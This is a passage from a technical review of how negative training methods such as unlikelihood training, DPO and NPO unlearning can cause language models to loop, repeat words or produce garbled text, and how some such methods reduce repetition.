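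The probabilities of initially likely sentences rose faster and higher than those of random strings. Greedy decoding produces likely sentences, so its output is especially prone to looping.

*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found the same pattern in models of many sizes. Repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. A single repeated token was enough to start the effect. The effect also appears in speech models that listen and talk at the same time. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports that the more often researchers inserted the word *purple* into conversations where it had not occurred, the more often both models said it over the next 20 seconds.

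Sampling can get a model out of a loop, but the chance of escape falls quickly as the repeated tokens become more probable. Suppose a model is repeating a ten-token sentence and gives each repeated token a probability of 90%. It completes the next copy 35% of the time and writes about 0.5 more full copies on average. At 99% per token, it completes the next copy 90% of the time and writes between nine and ten more full copies on average.

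Induction heads in the network's attention layers copy earlier text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and raising the probability of whatever followed it. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, summarises work on "repetition neurons" that amplify this signal. Those in the middle layers tend to detect a repeating pattern, and those in the top layers push the model to continue it. Copying is useful for names and quotations, so training that removed it altogether would harm good text.

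Models can loop without negative training. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg et al., 2025) tested open reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, on competition maths problems. It counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model that had generated its training data looped in 4%. The smaller model looped in 51% of its responses on hard problems and 13% on easy ones.

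One explanation is that a model can get stuck in a loop when it can't learn which of several options is correct. In one experiment, a small Transformer was trained to walk through a graph to a goal. At one junction with five branches, the training walks took the correct branch 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. The model couldn't learn which branch was correct, so it spread the 70% over all five, giving each about 14%. This made returning to the start, at 30%, the most likely move. Greedy decoding went back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, although picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%.

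Pipis and colleagues then made one in every thousand training examples a pure loop. This barely changed the model's first choices, but once the model had started to loop, the probability of returning to the start of the loop rose towards 1.

One explanation for loops is imperfect learning, though the research behind it did not study negative gradients. A negative update could also cause loops. If it lowers the probability of a good continuation and spreads that probability over several alternatives, an easy repeat can become the most likely continuation even if its own probability rises only a little.

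### Suppressing a word without naming another

Spreading the removed probability over other tokens can also do harm directly. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 90%, ten other sensible words 0.5% each, and thousands of senseless tokens the remaining 5% between them. Removing the leading word leaves half the probability with the sensible words and half with the senseless tokens, so sampling at that position produces nonsense half the time instead of once in 20 draws. Gradient ascent shifts slightly more probability to the ten sensible words than a ban does, because it raises their logits faster than those of the senseless tokens, but the difference is small while each word has so little probability. Greedy decoding would hide the problem, since it would pick one of the sensible words.

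Whole responses also share a fixed total probability. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that if the preferred and rejected answers both lose probability, responses outside the training data must gain it, and reports an experiment that confirms this shift. The shift alone doesn't make the text bad, because most good answers to a prompt are also outside the training data. The effect depends on which responses gain probability, as in Razin and colleagues' distinction between benign and catastrophic displacement.

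*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyzes where the probability goes in a very simple model that ignores word order and has one logit per word, which it uses at every position. DPO on a pair of equally long responses raises each word's logit in proportion to how much more often the word appears in the preferred response. The paper proves that probability moves to sequences made up only of the words whose count in the preferred response exceeds their count in the other by the most.

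Suppose the preferred response is "the train was late", the rejected one is "the train was purple", and the vocabulary contains just these five words, all equally likely at first. DPO raises the logit of *late*, lowers that of *purple* and leaves the others unchanged. Once the two logits have each moved by 1, the probability of the preferred sentence has risen from 0.16% to 0.20%. Once they have each moved by 3, it has fallen to 0.007%, even though the log-probability margin between the preferred and rejected sentences has grown throughout. The model now writes "late late late late" 57% of the time.

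A real language model takes account of word order, so it has much better ways to separate the two sentences. The example still helps explain repetition after DPO, because the model ends up repeating one word even though the squeeze cancels exactly. It cancels because the two responses have the same number of words and the model predicts the same distribution everywhere.

### When common words lose probability

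Most words in a bad response are ordinary. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, studied what happens when unlearning penalises every word in a text the model should forget. They divided these words into unwanted words, such as the city where an invented author was born, and general words, such as *the* and *was*.

They tried two ways of sorting the words. In one, they asked ChatGPT which words answered the question. In the other, they hid one word at a time and had DistilBERT, a small language model, guess it from the rest. If DistilBERT guessed correctly, they counted the word as general.

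One experiment trained Llama-2 7B to forget 5% of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. Negative preference optimization (NPO) on the full answers cut model utility from 0.76 to 0.11. Penalising only the unwanted words raised that final utility to only 0.21. The loss on the general words still rose, although they weren't penalised. Every word's probability depends on the same parameters, so penalising only the unwanted words doesn't confine the damage to them.

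Zhou and colleagues made two further changes. They added ordinary training on the general words in the forgotten answers, which kept the loss on those words low and slowed the fall in utility. They also replaced NPO's push with one on the raw logit of each unwanted word. NPO lowers a word's probability, and one way to do that is to raise the logits of other words. The new loss compares the unwanted word's logit with its value in the original model:

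−(2/β) · log σ(β(z_ref − z))

where z is the average logit of the unwanted words and z_ref is its value before unlearning. The push lowers only those logits, and it fades as they fall. In terms of the single-position analysis, this is the drop without the sharpening move, much like banning a token at decoding. They call the combined method targeted preference optimization (TPO).

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility |
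|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Retrained without the authors | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| NPO on all words | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| NPO on unwanted words only | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| TPO | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| NPO on all words, plus retained text | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| TPO, plus retained text | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The comparison favours TPO somewhat, because Zhou and colleagues tuned β for TPO but left it at the default of 0.1 for NPO. TPO's advantage also depends on the task. On the MUSE benchmark, the model must forget news articles or whole books. When training included no retained text, every method left the model with almost no retained knowledge, except one that barely forgot anything. TPO scored zero on both parts of the benchmark. With retained text, TPO scored 40.2 on Books, compared with 10.6 for NPO and 52.7 for SimNPO.

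A model could satisfy the logit loss without forgetting anything, because lowering every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. Zhou and colleagues note another limitation, that their method requires the unwanted information to be in particular words. Dangerous knowledge about biology, for example, is spread across many ordinary words, so no list of words would isolate it.

### Errors that build on one another

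An odd token also changes the context for every token after it, and teacher forcing gives the model little practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Welleck and colleagues list this as a flaw of ordinary training, because one imperfect prediction can lead to further errors.

The amount of garbled text depends on how quickly the model recovers as well as how often it slips. If a model slips from sound to garbled text with a probability of 0.1% per token, and returns with a probability of 10% per token, about 1% of its text will be garbled in the long run. If the chance of recovery falls to 0.1%, that share rises to 50%, even though the chance of slipping is unchanged. Negative training could make slips more likely by giving senseless tokens more probability, and recovery less likely by damaging predictions in the contexts that follow those tokens.

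Models trained in the ordinary way recover fairly well from repetition. Xu and colleagues discuss 2021 experiments in which He, Zhang and others prompted a model with its own repetitive sentences, and it still went on to write good text. Those experiments used sampling, where a randomly drawn word can break the pattern so that the model no longer has the same context to copy from. Greedy decoding is more likely to continue the pattern.

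Pipis and colleagues also conclude that accumulating errors can promote looping but aren't necessary for it, because their graph model looped without them. The search agents that Wu and colleagues trained may show both accumulating errors and looping, since they first produced odd symbols and later repeated one word. But no one has measured how a model's rate of recovery changes during negative training, so this route has the least direct evidence of the four.

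### Why suppression can also improve text

Welleck and colleagues used a negative update to reduce repetition in generated text. Under greedy decoding, 43% of their ordinary model's n-grams were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The model already favored repetition when predicting a single next word. Its top prediction had appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the word that people actually wrote. Its top predictions also included about 40% fewer distinct words than the real text.

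The method has two versions, which penalise different words. The token-level version works on human text and penalises every earlier word in the passage unless it is the correct next word. The sequence-level version lets the model continue a 50-word opening by 100 words, then penalises each word in a run that repeats an earlier one. Training with the sequence-level version took only 1,500 updates.

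The table gives the share of four-word runs that are repeats. Beam search, which here keeps ten partial continuations, returns the most likely one. The last column shows how crowdworkers compared each model's beam-search continuations with those from the ordinary model.

| Training | Repeats, greedy | Repeats, beam search | Perplexity | Preferred over ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 | |
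| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 | 57% |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 | 71% |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 | 82% |
| Human text | 0.6% | | | |

The 57% preference was not statistically significant, but the other two were. Crowdworkers preferred the model with both penalties to the ordinary model with nucleus sampling in 59% of comparisons, which was also not a significant difference. Nucleus sampling draws each word from the smallest set of words whose combined probability reaches a given share. A smaller group of language researchers preferred the model with both penalties in 83% of comparisons.

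Several features of unlikelihood training kept it from causing collapse. The penalised words were mostly ones that the model overrated, so lowering their probability corrected an error. The unlikelihood loss also has little effect on words that are already unlikely. The model kept learning from human text too, either in the same update as the penalty or in about half of the sequence-stage updates, so training also specified which words should become more likely.

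Later tests were less favourable. Xu and colleagues retrained the same kind of model and scored its text with MAUVE, which rates a set of generated texts from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembles human writing. Under greedy decoding, the ordinary model scored 0.34, the model trained with the token-level penalty scored 0.57, and the model trained with both penalties scored 0.48. The model with both penalties repeated itself least, but its continuations often had little to do with the opening. When it sampled from its 50 most likely words, only 0.09% of its four-word runs were repeats, compared with 1.1% in human text. A model can also repeat itself too little, because people repeat names and set phrases for good reasons.

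Self-reinforcement also remained in the models with the token-level and sequence-level penalties. When Xu and colleagues fed them repeated sentences, the probability of another repeat still rose with each copy.

Their own method, DITTO, trains directly on such repeated sentences. For a word with probability p in the current copy and p′ in the previous copy, the loss is

−log(1 − |p − λp′|)

where training treats p′ as fixed. With λ at 0.5, the loss is lowest when each copy is half as likely as the one before. Unlike the plain unlikelihood loss, this loss gives the model a target above zero, so it pushes the probability back up if it falls too far. DITTO scored 0.77 on MAUVE and had a perplexity of 24.33, compared with 25.68 for the ordinary model. Its greedy text still contained 22% repeats, far more than the 7.6% with both unlikelihood penalties, but human judges preferred it in 65% of comparisons.

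Preference training can also reduce repetition. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (2023) used pairs of continuations from a fine-tuned GPT-2. The rejected continuation contained repeats, and the preferred one came from a decoder that blocked them. DPO brought repetition close to the human level and increased the text's overlap with human responses. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) reports that DPO also reduced three kinds of repetitive output in a working system, using rejected responses that contained 2, 4, 8 or 16 copies of the same pattern. In both cases, training pushed down the probability of the repeats themselves.

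### Squeezing and repetition in actual text

DPO can also increase repetition, and the squeezing effect is one proposed explanation. Ren writes in his thesis that the effect amplifies the "repeater phenomenon". In the abstract of their earlier paper, Ren and Sutherland are more cautious. They offer a "hypothetical explanation" of why fine-tuned models repeat simple phrases, and separately use squeezing to explain why long DPO runs make even the desired answers less likely. Their main evidence is the rising probability of the top-ranked tokens as the model reads fixed text, which doesn't measure how often the model repeats itself in text it writes.

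In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to play the therapist in Chinese-language dialogues with autistic children, then used DPO to stop it from agreeing with a child's mistakes. The preferred and rejected answers were short and differed by only a few words. DPO raised the share of repeated four-token runs in the model's answers from 0.98% after supervised fine-tuning to 4.13%, and the average answer grew from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens.

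Researchers traced the DPO model's longer answers to the token that ends a response. Where a reference answer stopped, the DPO model gave this token much less probability than the fine-tuned model did. A model that continues past a complete answer has little left to write except repetition.

One alternative to DPO doubles the weight on the words that differ between the two answers and halves the weight on the shared words, but only in the rejected answer. This reduced repetition to 0.33%. Both methods changed the probabilities of the differing words by about the same amount, but DPO changed those of the shared words more.

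This connects repetition to penalties on common words more directly than to squeezing. Lai and colleagues measured the end marker and the shared words, which doesn't show whether the top token gained probability at the expense of the others. Besides softening the penalty, the reweighting adds some ordinary training on the shared words. These words keep their full reward in the preferred answer, so where the two answers have the same preceding text, half of that reward remains after the penalty. SimPO, another preference method that pushes down rejected answers, kept repetition at 0.36% on the same data, so negative updates alone don't explain DPO's result.

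The closest test of squeezing is a reinforcement-learning run in which YSS and colleagues penalised only unlikely tokens. The text became repetitive or generic. This shows that squeezing can produce bad text when the other updates that normally offset it to some degree are absent.

Other results suggest different causes. Li and colleagues' Llama-2 model began repeating a token that a squeeze at a single position would not have favoured. DPO led to repetition in the word-order-free model without any squeeze.

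The argument that squeezing contributes to repetition after DPO therefore combines two findings. Ren and Sutherland found that top-ranked tokens gain probability, and Xu and colleagues found that likelier sentences loop more readily. But Xu and colleagues compared different sentences in one model, not the same sentence before and after a squeeze. A direct test would weaken only the squeeze, perhaps with Luo and colleagues' correction at the output layer, and count repeats in both greedy and sampled text. If DPO also increased repeats in greedy text, squeezing at single positions could not be the whole cause, because it doesn't change which token ranks first.
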